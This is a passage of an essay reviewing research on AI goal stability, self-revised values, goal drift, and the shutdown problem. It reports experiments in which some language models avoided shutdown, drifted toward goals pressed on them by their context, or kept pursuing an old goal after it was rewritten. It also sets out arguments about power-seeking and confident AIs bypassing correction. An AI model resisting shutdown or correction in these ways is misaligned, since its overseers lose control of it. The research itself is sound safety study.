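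In its improvement runs, Grok-4 soon settled on a nearly fixed text and kept adding a word or two to it. One new version differed from the last only by the phrase "health literacy", a change Grok-4 described as a genuine step forward. In its happiness runs, GPT-5.1 kept giving itself new permissions, such as to feel glad that it existed and to like how it worked. By version 20, one of these prompts was 2,813 words long.

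Gemini-3 Pro gave itself a series of characters in its happiness runs. In one run, version 14 was the Weaver, which took joy in connecting threads. Version 15 wrote that a tapestry is dead and doesn't grow, and became the Gardener. Version 16 described the Gardener's responsibilities as a burden and became Resonance. Version 17 called resonating with everyone heavy and became the Prism. By version 19 it was the Weaver again, and by version 20 it was the Gardener again.

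Twenty steps are too few to show that Gemini would have kept cycling forever, and the characters may have changed more than their underlying values. But the run shows how a cycle can arise. Each version looked for a fault in the one before it, and none checked whether its own changes would bring back a fault from an earlier version.

The Claude runs fit the claim better, but they are weak evidence for it. Each run ended when the model declared itself finished, so we don't know whether Claude would have left the prompt alone if asked again. The instructions also told every model that stopping was acceptable. The weights never changed, so the same trained network judged every version of the prompt, whereas the seventh self in Armstrong's story judges the world by its own values. Claude's decision to stop may reflect habits from its training that no edit to the prompt could have changed.

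### Could the models tell an improvement from a change?

A local stopping rule works only if the agent notices when its goals require no more change. The models differed greatly in how carefully they checked for this. Claude Opus wrote 88 drafts and adopted 25, while GPT-4o wrote 252 and adopted 243. The two Claude models held 14 to 18 test conversations per step, and the two OpenAI models held fewer than three. But testing alone didn't make a model stop. In its improvement runs, Grok-4 reused questions from earlier steps 37 times, more than any other model, but never declared any of those runs finished.

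Stroganov checked whether the changes in the improvement runs had affected the models' answers. The model answered one of its own test questions twice, first with the older prompt and then with its replacement. The same model, using the older prompt, then judged which answer was better without knowing which prompt had produced each. It judged each pair in both orders, and if its choice depended on the order, the pair counted as indistinguishable.

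| Model | Comparisons | New prompt better | Old prompt better | Indistinguishable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 18 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The judge did not consistently prefer either answer in any of GPT-4o's 20 comparisons, which covered the long run up to version 96. By its own judgement, GPT-5.1 made its answers worse more often than better, because its longer prompts led to wordier and less concrete replies.

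Most of Claude's wins came when the judge compared its first prompt with an empty one. After that, the two Claude models made only three more changes in these runs. In the six comparisons that tested those changes, the new prompt was better in two, worse in two and indistinguishable in two, so Claude seems to have lost little by stopping early. Even a first prompt didn't reliably help. Across the five models, it beat an empty prompt in nine of 16 comparisons and lost in five.

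A model that judges its own answers can't establish that they are objectively better. The result for GPT-4o may also have arisen because a judge that nearly always favours whichever answer comes first will miss real differences. Either way, GPT-4o had no reliable way to measure its progress, although it consistently reported progress in its notes. Stroganov searched 631 notes and declarations from the improvement runs and found none in which a model considered that a good test result might have been luck, and no model repeated a test to check.

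Armstrong's agents stop modifying themselves at bad points, whereas GPT-4o kept making changes after they had stopped affecting its answers. Someone who read only the prompts might have thought its goals were still developing.

### Values that recur

Stroganov also examined which values the models wrote down. Claude Sonnet 4.5 split the first and last prompts of every run into separate statements and labelled each one, and a set of rules sorted the labels into 21 groups. Only clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared in at least five of the nine runs of every model. Helpfulness narrowly missed this threshold because it appeared in four of GPT-4o's runs. No model wrote down a value that favoured deception, manipulation or the pursuit of power.

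The shared values already appeared in the first version, before any revision. The companies had trained all these models to be helpful and honest assistants, so the models may simply have described what they already were. To test this, Stroganov asked five of them directly about their values, without a system prompt or editing tools. Each model's final prompts resembled its own answers more than those of any other model. The differences were small, partly because the direct answers usually mentioned 11 to 13 of the 14 kinds of value he was counting.

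He then measured whether different runs of one model ended with similar values. The measure, called Jaccard similarity, divides the number of values that two prompts share by the number that appear in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A prompt that mentions honesty, curiosity and care and one that mentions honesty, curiosity and safety share two of four values, so their similarity score is 0.5. Pairs of final prompts averaged 0.59 when the same model wrote both and 0.48 when different models did. Shuffling the models' names among the prompts lowered the same-model average to 0.49, so the difference is very unlikely to be chance. The difference was largest for GPT-5.1, whose runs averaged 0.77.

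Stroganov treats this as evidence of attractor states, but all 54 runs began with the same empty prompt. A process has an attractor if it reaches the same place from different starting points, and runs that start the same way may end the same way without one. A better test would start the same model from prompts that value, say, obedience, wealth and solitude, and see whether it still arrived at honesty and curiosity. That would show that the weights can correct a bad prompt, whereas if the model kept the prompt's values, the starting point would matter much more than these results suggest.

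The values were also less stable than comparing the start and end of each run suggests. In 22 of the 54 runs, a model stopped mentioning honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty at some step after mentioning it earlier. The Claude models removed more values than they added as they shortened their prompts. Gemini-3 Pro and GPT-4o removed and added values at about the same rate, so the number stayed roughly constant. These counts depend on a list of keywords, though, and a model can stop mentioning honesty without becoming dishonest.

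The happiness instruction often led models to leave the user out of their stated purpose. On average, 99% of the prompts from improvement runs mentioned the user, compared with 31% of those from happiness runs. Eight of the 18 final happiness prompts described no user. The instruction specified that the aim was the model's happiness, not the user's, but it didn't require a prompt that left users out. By version 10 of one happiness run, GPT-4o had also removed every reference to being an AI.

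### Eight words

One run looks like good evidence that revision leads to something simple. Under the happiness instruction, Claude Sonnet's first prompt was 269 words and the next was 371. It then cut the text to 188 words, 73, 50 and finally eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." Sonnet concluded that values produce behaviour without instructions for carrying them out. It tested the eight-word version and found no loss of ability compared with the 50-word one.

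Cutting the prompt to eight words resembles Ngo's value systematization. But the prompt didn't have to spell out how to be a good assistant, because Sonnet's weights still contained everything it had learned about that. A model with an empty prompt already behaves like a trained assistant, so the cuts may have brought Sonnet closer to its default behaviour without simplifying its goals. The final text also lists three values and doesn't combine them into one objective.

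Some other models lengthened their prompts. All three of GPT-5.1's happiness prompts grew from around 400 words to at least 889, and one of Grok-4's improvement prompts grew from a single 78-word sentence to a 212-word list. GPT-4o's long run showed no lasting trend in length after about the first ten versions. If language models generally tended to shorten their stated values, these prompts should have become shorter too.

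### Values in a working agent

Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, tested whether a value statement changes what a model does, using an agent that repeatedly improves a program. The agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5, worked in 15 sessions of up to 30 minutes, each starting from the code saved in the previous session. Before each session, it read an instruction file that included a short statement of values.

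The researchers wrote four such statements, based on psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values: openness to change, conservation, self-enhancement and self-transcendence. They instructed the agent to prefer bold changes to small, safe ones in the openness statement, and to reuse proven methods in the conservation statement. For comparison, some agents read only that they had no values, and others read irrelevant text of about the same length. The researchers ran each version ten times on each of six tasks, including packing circles into a square and playing the game 2048.

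They compared groups of runs by this measure:

δ = P(a run from the first group scores higher) − P(a run from the second group scores higher)

A score of +1 means every run in the first group beat every run in the second. Across all six tasks, openness scored +0.38 compared with no values, and conservation scored −0.27. The effect varied a lot between tasks, and openness gave no advantage at 2048. The irrelevant text made little difference overall, although it seemed to lower scores at 2048.

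The clearest contrast came from AHC039, a programming-contest problem about drawing a polygon that satisfies certain constraints. Every openness run beat every conservation run. All the openness programs searched freely for regions to enclose, while all the conservation programs built their polygons out of columns. So about 130 words of values changed both the agent's choice of algorithm and its performance.

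### When the agent can edit its values

In those experiments, the researchers restored the original statement before each session. In a further test on the polygon problem, Liang and colleagues let the agent rewrite its values in every session and keep the changes. The safety rules stayed fixed. The average final scores were:

| Starting values | Fixed values | Agent may edit them |
|---|---|---|
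| Openness | 571,927 | 557,242 |
| Self-transcendence | 559,474 | 548,128 |
| None | 550,220 | 552,375 |
| Irrelevant text | 549,616 | 542,313 |
| Self-enhancement | 546,739 | 540,794 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 |
| Gap between highest and lowest | 60,383 | 20,391 |

The gap shrank to about a third of its size. Openness still did best and conservation worst, but openness fell and conservation rose. These were the only statistically significant changes.

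Two agents can earn similar scores with very different values, so similar scores do not show that the agents' values were converging. Some of the fall in score for openness may not reflect a change of values. When the researchers rewrote the openness statement as strict rules while keeping its priorities, the average score fell by about 12,000 points. Rewriting it in terms of outcomes lowered the score by about 11,000. Self-editing lowered it by about 15,000, so much of that loss could have come from new wording or greater length.

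The rise for conservation is harder to explain this way, because none of the researchers' rewrites of that statement improved the score significantly. The agent could see how well its program did on practice problems, so it may have relaxed advice that was limiting its performance. If so, it was treating its values as instrumental goals, which it had no reason to preserve once they stopped raising the score.

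In a preliminary reading, Liang and colleagues found that the edited statements tended to grow to several times their original length and that most became highly specific to the task. This looks more like value concretization than systematization, since the guidance applied to fewer situations. Whether the statements became simpler depends on what "simple" means, because they became narrower but took longer to describe. The researchers didn't test whether the edited statements helped with other problems.

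The experiment therefore offers little support for the claim that an agent settles on a short objective. It is also a limited test of that claim, because the agent always had a definite task and a score, which the researchers supplied at the start. Someone who expects ill-defined goals to become simple could reply that the score was the simple objective all along, and that the agent was adapting its values to serve it. But the agent didn't arrive at that objective by revising its values.

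### Restoring the old description

*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) argues that restoring an agent's original text after its edits turn out badly may not restore its original behaviour, because the agent may have stored memories while following the edited text. The paper was motivated by Aineko, a live agent with memory, internet access and character files that it can edit, but it reports no measurements of how Aineko changed.

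In the experiment, Tallam edited the description and not the agent. GPT-4.1-mini began with a description of itself as careful and open about uncertainty. The edited description called for concise, decisive answers with few caveats. While following it, the agent dealt with users who rewarded speed and confidence, and decided which of these exchanges to store in memory. Tallam then restored the first description and kept the memories. GPT-4.1 judged the agent's answers to five difficult questions, such as whether to approve a contract or how to handle a suspicious payment:

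| Condition | Strength of the edited style | Fit with the current description |
|---|---|---|
| Original description, no memories | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, no memories | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, with memories | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Original description restored, memories kept | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The share of the change that survived was:

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

Restoring the original text therefore left about two-thirds of the shift in style in place. Someone who read only the description would have found nothing wrong. The experiment is small, and the same family of models both produced and judged the answers.

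Tallam then ran a larger pilot on GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which used ten questions and measured how far the meaning of each answer had moved from the original. By this measure, the surviving share was 0.78 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.80 for Claude Haiku. But the memories in this pilot were 50 short technical questions and answers that Tallam had written in advance. They were unrelated to the edited description, so they are unlikely to have preserved its priorities, although their brevity may have encouraged short answers. Tallam concedes that almost any added text might have moved the answers as far. A condition that restored the description and also cleared the memories would have helped to separate these explanations, but the pilot did not include one.

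The first experiment is still a reason to be careful about what counts as part of an agent's goal structure, because a record of past exchanges can influence later choices even if nobody thinks of it as a statement of goals. An agent that restored a protected copy of its original values after a bad revision would also have to decide which memories to discard, and by then it might be relying on those memories for its work.

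### Drift without editing

Language models can also stray from a goal that nobody has edited. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, gave models a portfolio to manage for a fictional investment firm. The system prompt set one goal, such as maximising profit, which called for different stocks than a competing goal, such as minimising carbon emissions. Over 30 simulated quarters, the models read news reports and emails from investors and staff that favoured the competing goal, though none told them to switch.

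The researchers measured drift by comparing each agent with one that faced no pressure. If an agent put 80% of its budget into the right stocks without pressure and 60% with it, its drift was 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. When the prompt simply stated the goal, the four models' drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for maximising profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for minimising emissions. A prompt that called the goal the agent's "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly for every model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted least, and in the hardest setting it kept to its goal almost perfectly over more than 100,000 tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

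In another version, the prompt asked the agent to pursue a second goal for a while as a step towards its main one. For example, an agent meant to reduce emissions might first have to build up the firm's assets. The longer it spent on the temporary goal, the worse it did at switching back. Arike and colleagues found signs that this happens because models become more likely to continue an existing pattern as the text in their context grows, although the result resembles the case of the man who came to want money for its own sake.

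Newer models resist this pressure much better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran the trading simulation on eight models or variants, with a more explicit prompt and a different score:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right stocks − money in the wrong stocks) / total budget

An agent with everything in the right stocks scores 0, and one with everything in the wrong stocks scores 1. Every model except GPT-4o-mini stayed at 0 for all 30 steps, apart from small fluctuations.

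The researchers then asked each model to take over from a GPT-4o-mini agent that had already drifted. The system prompt still stated the original goal, but the models could see the 30 steps GPT-4o-mini had taken. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further from the goal. Versions that reasoned before acting did better, but only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the goal. In a harder test, with 32 steps on a temporary goal before the main one, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten steps of taking over. Most of the others recognised the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but failed to sell the wrong stocks they already held.

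This matters for agents that revise themselves, because each version typically inherits some record of what earlier versions did. A successor could have an accurate statement of the goal and still copy its predecessor's mistakes. But Menon and colleagues ran similar tests in a simulated emergency room, where agents ranked patients for treatment, and concluded that the influence of earlier steps depends heavily on the environment.

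None of this drift is evidence that agents move towards simpler goals. Agents moved towards lower emissions when their goal was profit, and towards profit when their goal was lower emissions. The two goals take about equally few words to describe, so a preference for simplicity would have been hard to detect. The agents drifted towards whatever the surrounding text encouraged, which is a reason to expect different agents to end up with different goals.

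Menon and colleagues also tested whether models follow a new written goal when their history still reflects the old one. After a model had spent 15 steps maximising profit, they rewrote its original system prompt to ask for low emissions, without announcing the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, and the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually did too. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. An agent that behaves like these two could rewrite its own statement of values and then go on acting as it had before.

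## Is an agent with unsettled goals safer than one with a well-specified goal?

Goal drift sounds like a fault, but people might welcome it in a machine that started with a bad goal. Whether unsettled goals make an agent safer depends partly on how close its goals are to what people want. Suppose an AI runs a city's hospitals:

| | Near to what people want | Far from what people want |
|---|---|---|
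| Settled goals | It cares for patients as the city wishes and refuses changes that would make it care less | It maximises the number of patients it discharges, sends sick people home and resists correction |
| Unsettled goals | It weighs health, comfort and cost sensibly, but may weigh them differently next year | It neglects some patients, but doctors may be able to talk it out of this |

People on both sides of this question often compare their own best case with the other side's worst. Those who defend unsettled goals often compare an agent that listens to doctors with one that maximises discharges, which is a well-specified goal but a bad one. Those who defend settled goals often compare a devoted carer with an agent that might turn into anything.

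A fairer comparison gives both kinds of agent the same chance q of starting near what people want. The settled agent stays where it starts. If the unsettled agent starts well, it goes bad with probability b, and if it starts badly, it comes right with probability c. Unsettled goals are then safer if:

(1 − q) × c > q × b

The table shows how large b can be before settled goals become the safer choice:

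| Chance of a good start (q) | If half of bad starts come right | If a tenth of bad starts come right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.6% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 10% | No limit | 90% |

The more confident people are that they can specify a good goal, the more they risk by leaving an agent's goals unsettled. This simple model treats all good outcomes as equally good and all bad ones as equally bad. Most arguments on either side are about how large b and c would be.

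### The cost of a fixed mistake

A settled agent with a bad goal will usually resist correction, and one commenter under nostalgebraist's first post calls this design inherently dogmatic. Once the agent is powerful enough to stop people switching it off, its makers cannot try again. If each attempt at specifying a goal has a 10% chance of success, ten independent attempts give a 65% chance that at least one works.

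The harm from a mistake depends on how the agent divides its resources. In the same discussion, Quintin Pope argues that an AI's values can partly overlap with people's, so a small error need not leave the future worthless. But if returns are linear, an agent that gives people's wishes slightly less weight than a goal of its own will devote no resources to them, like the agent with three values.

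The agent might also have a goal that makes it accept correction. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that staying switched on can help with one of an agent's goals without being best for all of them together. An agent that wants paperclips and also wants to respect its makers' wishes may let them switch it off, even if that means fewer paperclips. The case against fixed goals therefore assumes both that the agent's makers are likely to leave out something important and that the goals they do include won't make it accept correction.

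### Open to persuasion

nostalgebraist hopes for an AGI that is morally uncertain and open to persuasion. Even that AGI might replace humans as the dominant species, which nostalgebraist thinks would be bad, but much better than the disaster that a powerful agent with a fixed goal would probably cause. One person who replied agrees that an AGI with complicated training would probably be morally uncertain, but doubts that people could persuade an AGI much smarter than themselves.

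An agent open to persuasion is also open to bad influences. If the hospital AI listens to doctors, it may also listen to a drug company's salesman. The trading agents in the drift experiments moved towards whatever goal the surrounding messages favoured. nostalgebraist's hope depends on the agent responding more to good reasons than to bad ones, and continuing to do so when it can out-argue everyone it meets.

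Another commenter under the post places hope in "proto-agents", AGIs without clear goals. The commenter considers humans proto-agents too, because they have no fanatical dedication to anything and their few stark preferences stop being urgent after a little effort. The commenter expects humans and AI proto-agents to share some broad purposes, such as mastering manufacturing and preventing dangerous AI, and to spend a long time working out what else they want. If neither starts with clear preferences, it might make little difference which of them does the thinking. AIs that had learned from human writing might then give human wishes considerable weight, even if people had lost control.

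The commenter presents this as a hope for a "technical miracle" and regrets not having a more reliable plan. That hope depends on minds without clear goals reaching similar conclusions. But two students who haven't chosen careers can still have very different temperaments, which may determine what they choose.

Some of people's apparent safety may come from having limited desires rather than vague ones. *faul_sname's shortform*, a LessWrong thread, discusses "homeostatic" agents, whose drives subside once satisfied, as hunger does after a meal. One contributor thinks such agents have a considerable advantage wherever cooperation is beneficial. The contributor considers the objection that a clever maximiser could pretend to be homeostatic, and replies that this would take a lot of work, because the maximiser would have to decide which drives to imitate and keep judging whether to drop the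 act. A homeostatic agent can still have a definite goal, though, such as keeping a room at 20 degrees, as a thermostat does.

### Many weak constraints

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) proposes spreading an agent's motivation across many weak constraints. The title refers to a story in which an AI whose goal is to make people happy puts them all on a dopamine drip. Loosemore thinks this story assumes a machine with explicit goal statements, a formula for expected utility, and absolute trust in its own conclusions.

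In his alternative, "swarm relaxation", many small elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many of the constraints between them as they can. The agent's motivation works the same way, so it takes a lot of context into account, and no single wrong statement of a goal can ruin everything.

Suppose an AI scores plans against 100 constraints, each worth one point. Ordinary medical care satisfies 70 of them. The dopamine drip satisfies 5, including "people report feeling happy". A mistake about one constraint can change the 65-point difference by at most 2, so the AI would have to be wrong about at least 33 constraints before it preferred the drip. An AI that maximised only reported happiness could choose the drip without any mistake in its reasoning.

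This protection depends on the constraints failing independently. If the AI learned them all from the same records, one flaw in those records could distort dozens of them. The AI might also change how it combines them, for example by deciding that happiness should count a hundred times as much as anything else.

Loosemore also argues that a superintelligent machine would know its reasoning was fallible. If its makers told it that the dopamine plan was an error, it should take this as evidence that something had gone wrong. A machine that ignored such evidence would probably have made too many other mistakes to become superintelligent.

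Yudkowsky had raised a problem for machines that check their plans with people. If such a machine's goal is for its programmers to be satisfied with its code, it might rewire their brains to make them satisfied. Loosemore answers that a machine required to check its plans before acting would have to check that one too. This is a good answer if the machine treats its goal as an attempt to state what its makers meant. But a machine whose goal is just reported happiness can recognize that its makers meant something else and still keep its plan, because it isn't mistaken about how to achieve that goal.

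Loosemore defends his design by noting that about seven billion minds of roughly this kind already exist, whereas nobody has built a human-level mind of the logical kind. Human minds show that the design can produce intelligence, but they are weaker evidence that it is safe. As Armstrong suggested, people may behave well largely because their power is limited.

### A goal that settles after testing

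Even if an unsettled agent is pleasant and reasonable today, it may settle on a goal later, when it is far more powerful. If testers watch an agent in 300 varied situations and it never misbehaves, they can be about 95% confident that it would misbehave in fewer than 1% of similar situations. But that estimate applies to the agent with its present goals, and those may have changed by the time it is more powerful.

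Tests can also miss problems with a settled goal. The maze network passed every test until the cheese was moved. But every new test adds to what people know about a settled goal, while some earlier results may no longer apply if the goal changes.

A commenter under nostalgebraist's post goes further, arguing that if a superintelligent process can rewrite how an agent's whole mind works, we can't predict what the later agent will be like by analysing the present one. Even if the present agent has no overall goal, the later one might. The commenter sees this as a reason for theorists to study reflectively stable minds, since those are the ones they have some hope of analysing. The objection is weaker if there are parts of itself the agent can't rewrite.

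Seth Herd, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that a language model might change its goals just by thinking about them. He imagines "SuperClaude", a successor to Anthropic's Claude models that is helpful and kind, reasons at length, and has some long-term memory. It might go through these steps:

1. Its training teaches it to pursue goals that users give it and to check that each smaller task serves a larger purpose.
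2. It applies the same habit to the user's request and asks why it follows requests at all.
3. It finds no clear answer, because its top-level goals are implicit in its weights. Since misunderstanding a goal is an obstacle to achieving it, it has a reason to investigate.
4. It imagines unfamiliar situations, such as how its values would apply if it ran the world. Values that produced good behaviour in training may have strange implications there.
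5. It reaches a new interpretation of its goals, stores it in memory, and acts on it from then on.

Herd thinks the model's goals could then become rigid. An agent that notices its goals competing for time and resources has a reason to rank them and stop its later self from changing the ranking. Herd once hoped this would preserve the goals developers had given the agent, but he now thinks that outcome is unlikely by default, because an agent about to fix its priorities would first try to make sure it understood them.

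Training could discourage a model from reinterpreting its goals, since a model that abandons its task usually earns no reward. Herd doubts this would be enough, because the pressure against changing tasks fades once a model stops doing so in training. The model's habit of staying on task may then be only just strong enough for the situations it met in training. Developers could also train a model not to question its top-level goals, but they would still want it to think carefully about smaller goals and about what users mean, and Herd expects the two to be hard to separate.

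One commenter objected that thinking about a goal isn't the same as being able to change it. People can ask whether they want to feel thirsty, but they can't stop feeling thirsty by deciding to. Training may have shaped language models to follow instructions even more thoroughly than evolution shaped people to drink. Herd replied with the example of hunger strikers, who reason their way to a new goal and sometimes die for it, although they never stop feeling hungry. An adopted goal can control behaviour without removing the drive it opposes.

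Herd found no experiments that directly tested his idea, and he is unsure where such reasoning would lead. A model might conclude that it has no top-level goals and carry on as before. His argument only works if a model's stated conclusions about its goals can govern what it does for a long time. But in the trading experiments, rewriting a model's goal didn't always change its behaviour.

### Resources for whatever comes next

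An agent can want money, computing power or influence without having a settled goal. A commenter on nostalgebraist's post expects a mind that keeps changing its aims to pursue most of the same intermediate goals as one with a fixed aim. A student who can't decide between medicine, painting and politics still has a reason to save money, because money would help with all three.

Unsettled goals can make general resources more attractive to an agent. Suppose an agent can acquire either a specialised tool, worth 10 to one goal and nothing to any other, or general resources worth 8 to whatever goal it has next year. If it is sure to keep the goal that the tool serves, it chooses the tool. If it is equally likely to have any of three goals, including that one, the tool is worth only 3.3 on average, so the agent chooses the general resources. This assumes that it cares about achieving its future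 goals. An agent that cared only about its present goal might use up all its resources today so that its later self couldn't use them for something else.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar's *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) gives a formal argument that agents will tend to avoid shutdown. They consider all the goals that would have produced the right behaviour in training, then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or continue. For any goal that makes shutdown best, swapping the value of shutdown with the value of a state the agent could keep returning to makes a sufficiently patient agent prefer to continue. If there are n such states, there are n possible swaps, so shutdown is best for at most 1 in n + 1 of these goals. With nine such states, continuing is best for at least 90% of the goals.

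The result predicts what an agent will do only if training makes all these goals about equally likely, which Thorstad finds implausible. A person who has learned not to steal will leave an unattended albino snake alone, even if she has never seen one before and could do many other things with it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises a related objection to earlier theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues: we can infer little about what an agent will do with its actual values from what it would do under most rearrangements of them. Both objections work best for an agent whose values people can study, and are less reassuring about one that hasn't yet settled on its values.

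### A deliberate gap

Thornley proposes using incomplete preferences to stop agents from resisting shutdown. In *The Shutdown Problem*, he sets out three requirements for an agent: it shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, it doesn't try to prevent or cause that button press, and it otherwise pursues its goals competently.

A utility maximiser usually has a reason to interfere with its shutdown button. Suppose it expects 50 units of value if it stays on and 40 if someone switches it off. It will try to stop anyone from pressing the button. If the numbers were reversed, it would try to press the button itself. It would have no reason to interfere only if the two values were exactly equal, and even a slightly better opportunity the next day would end that balance.

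Thornley proved a more general version of this result. Thorstad lists its assumptions, which include that the agent has transitive preferences, works out its choices backwards from the last one, and cares about tampering with the button only for its effects.

Thornley's proposed solution is to train agents to have the same kind of gap in their preferences as the woman with two job offers, whose choice wasn't settled by an extra £500. The agents' gap would be between futures in which they run for different lengths of time. Such an agent could prefer one week of work to another, but it would have no preference between a week and a month. Making the month more productive therefore wouldn't give it a reason to block the button.

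In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) develop a way to train such agents. The agent earns less reward if it repeatedly chooses futures of the same length, so it learns to vary the length at random. They treat this randomness as the sign that the agent has no preference between lengths, since an agent with a preference would choose the same length every time.

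Researchers measure how evenly an agent spreads its choices with this formula, where p(l) is the probability that it runs for l steps:

neutrality = −Σ p(l) × log₂ p(l)

With two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, the maximum, while one that chooses the same length 90% of the time scores 0.47. A second measure, usefulness, compares what the agent achieves with the most it could have achieved in the same number of steps. Thorstad reports that Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to score close to the maximum on both measures in simple grid games.

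Thorstad objects that these agents give up too much. Suppose a game lasts two steps, long enough to collect one coin, but the agent can press a button to extend it to five steps and collect two. An agent that always extends the game gets two coins, while a neutral agent, which extends it half the time, averages 1.5. If the longer game offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would still extend it only half the time and would average 50.5. Both agents are perfectly useful by Cullen and colleagues' measure, because each collects as many coins as possible in the time it has. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that this measure differs from the ordinary idea of usefulness. Whether the loss is acceptable depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without such training.

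The proposal also requires the gap in the agent's preferences to last. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* argues that such gaps do not make an agent choose badly, but commenters on *What's hard about the shutdown problem* discuss "trammelling", in which the agent's choices fill the gaps in practice.

Thornley's proposal therefore doesn't support unsettled goals in general. His agent has definite preferences between futures of the same length, and its designers deliberately leave out preferences between futures of different lengths. An agent whose goals are otherwise unsettled might still firmly prefer staying on to shutting down. The proposal depends on whether training can leave out only the intended preferences, and whether an agent that can edit its own preferences would add them.

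Language models can resist shutdown even if nobody has given them an explicit utility function. Thorstad discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) told 13 models, partway through a series of maths problems, that asking for the next problem would switch them off. Three of them, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the models were asked to comply, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a separate test by researchers at Google DeepMind, three leading models stopped resisting once the instructions explained exactly how to comply. Much of the resistance may therefore have come from the models trying to finish their task. *ShutdownMod* (2026) offers a way to test this more widely, by adding shutdown requests to recordings of agents at work and letting the agents check that the requests are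 genuine.

### Being unsure of a goal and not having one

An AI that cares about people's wishes might shut down when asked, even if it would otherwise prefer to keep running. Thorstad compares this to telling his dog to drop something disgusting. The dog would rather eat it, but prefers dropping it to disobeying. The AI could also take the request as evidence of danger.

Suppose the AI thinks its plan has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. People would ask it to stop in 90% of the cases where a catastrophe was coming, and by mistake in 2% of the others. After a request, the chance of catastrophe is:

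(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.02) = 31%

If success is worth 10 and a catastrophe is worth −500, the plan's expected value was 4.9 before the request and about −149 after it, so the AI now has a good reason to shut down.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed building machines that reason in this way. They would aim to satisfy human preferences, but they would start out unsure what those preferences were and learn about them from what people do, including reaching for the off switch.

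For example, an AI might be considering whether to build a road through a town's wood. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the road would benefit the residents by 10 units and a 40% chance that it would harm them by 10. The residents know which is true and can stop the AI:

- Building at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Letting the residents decide is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

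The AI lets the residents decide because they know something that matters to its goal.

Suppose that a different AI has no ranking between the road and the wood. It may know exactly what the residents want, but its preferences give it no reason to follow their wishes or to ignore them. If its preferences change from day to day, it might favour the road on Tuesday and hurry to finish it before anyone can intervene.

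Both AIs might say they don't know whether they want a road, but Russell's AI has a well-specified goal, since it always ranks the road and the wood by what the residents prefer. It doesn't know which one they prefer. It would also protect this goal by refusing a change that made it stop caring about the residents. Russell's proposal is therefore an argument for making an AI uncertain about a definite goal, not for leaving its goal unsettled.

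The uncertain AI may not accept correction forever. Let p be its confidence that the residents would benefit from the road, and e the chance that they make the wrong decision. In this example, it prefers to let them decide only if e is less than 1 − p. If the residents are wrong 5% of the time, the values are:

| Confidence that the road is good | Build at once | Let residents decide | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
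| 60% | 2 | 5.5 | Let residents decide |
| 90% | 8 | 8.5 | Let residents decide |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.4 | Build at once |

As the AI becomes more confident, it has less reason to wait for correction. This does little harm if its confidence is justified, but if it is wrong, it may not let the residents stop it.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies an AI that has a reason to avoid shutdown because it knows something that people don't. For example, the AI might know that the town's only bridge is about to close, so residents will soon need the road. If it can't tell them, it may expect them to stop the work by mistake. Avoiding shutdown could then serve their interests, but an AI with a faulty idea of their interests could reason the same way. The paper warns that any measure of success the AI maximises may leave out some of what people care about.

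An agent might be safer with both uncertainty about human preferences and incomplete preferences of its own than with either alone. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) considers an AI that can let a person decide whether to shut it down, block its shutdown, or shut itself down. As its title indicates, the paper argues that safety requires both uncertainty and incomplete preferences.

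Russell's proposal depends on the AI's goal referring to what people want. If its makers accidentally gave it the goal of earning people's approval, it would learn about approval instead, and might try to win it by flattery. It would then have a settled but bad goal, even if it were uncertain about the details.

People's preferences may also be unsettled. The residents might have no view about the road, or might come to like whichever outcome they got. If so, asking them wouldn't resolve the AI's uncertainty, because they would have no definite preference to discover. The AI could also influence which preference they formed by showing them pictures of traffic jams or of bluebells before it asked.

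## Can goal change be kept within limits?

Even if people can't specify a good goal for an AI, they may be able to name some terrible ones. They could then let the agent revise its goals within a region that excludes them. Armstrong's *Values determined by “stopping” properties* suggests three ways to do this as a remedy for local stopping rules: penalising values for moving away from their starting point, removing the agent's influence over the revision, or restricting the methods of revision.

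A limit on goal change is useful only if it works for an agent whose goals are still ill-defined, because an agent with a well-defined goal already has a reason to keep that goal. The limit must also last in an agent that can delete it.

### Staying close to the starting values

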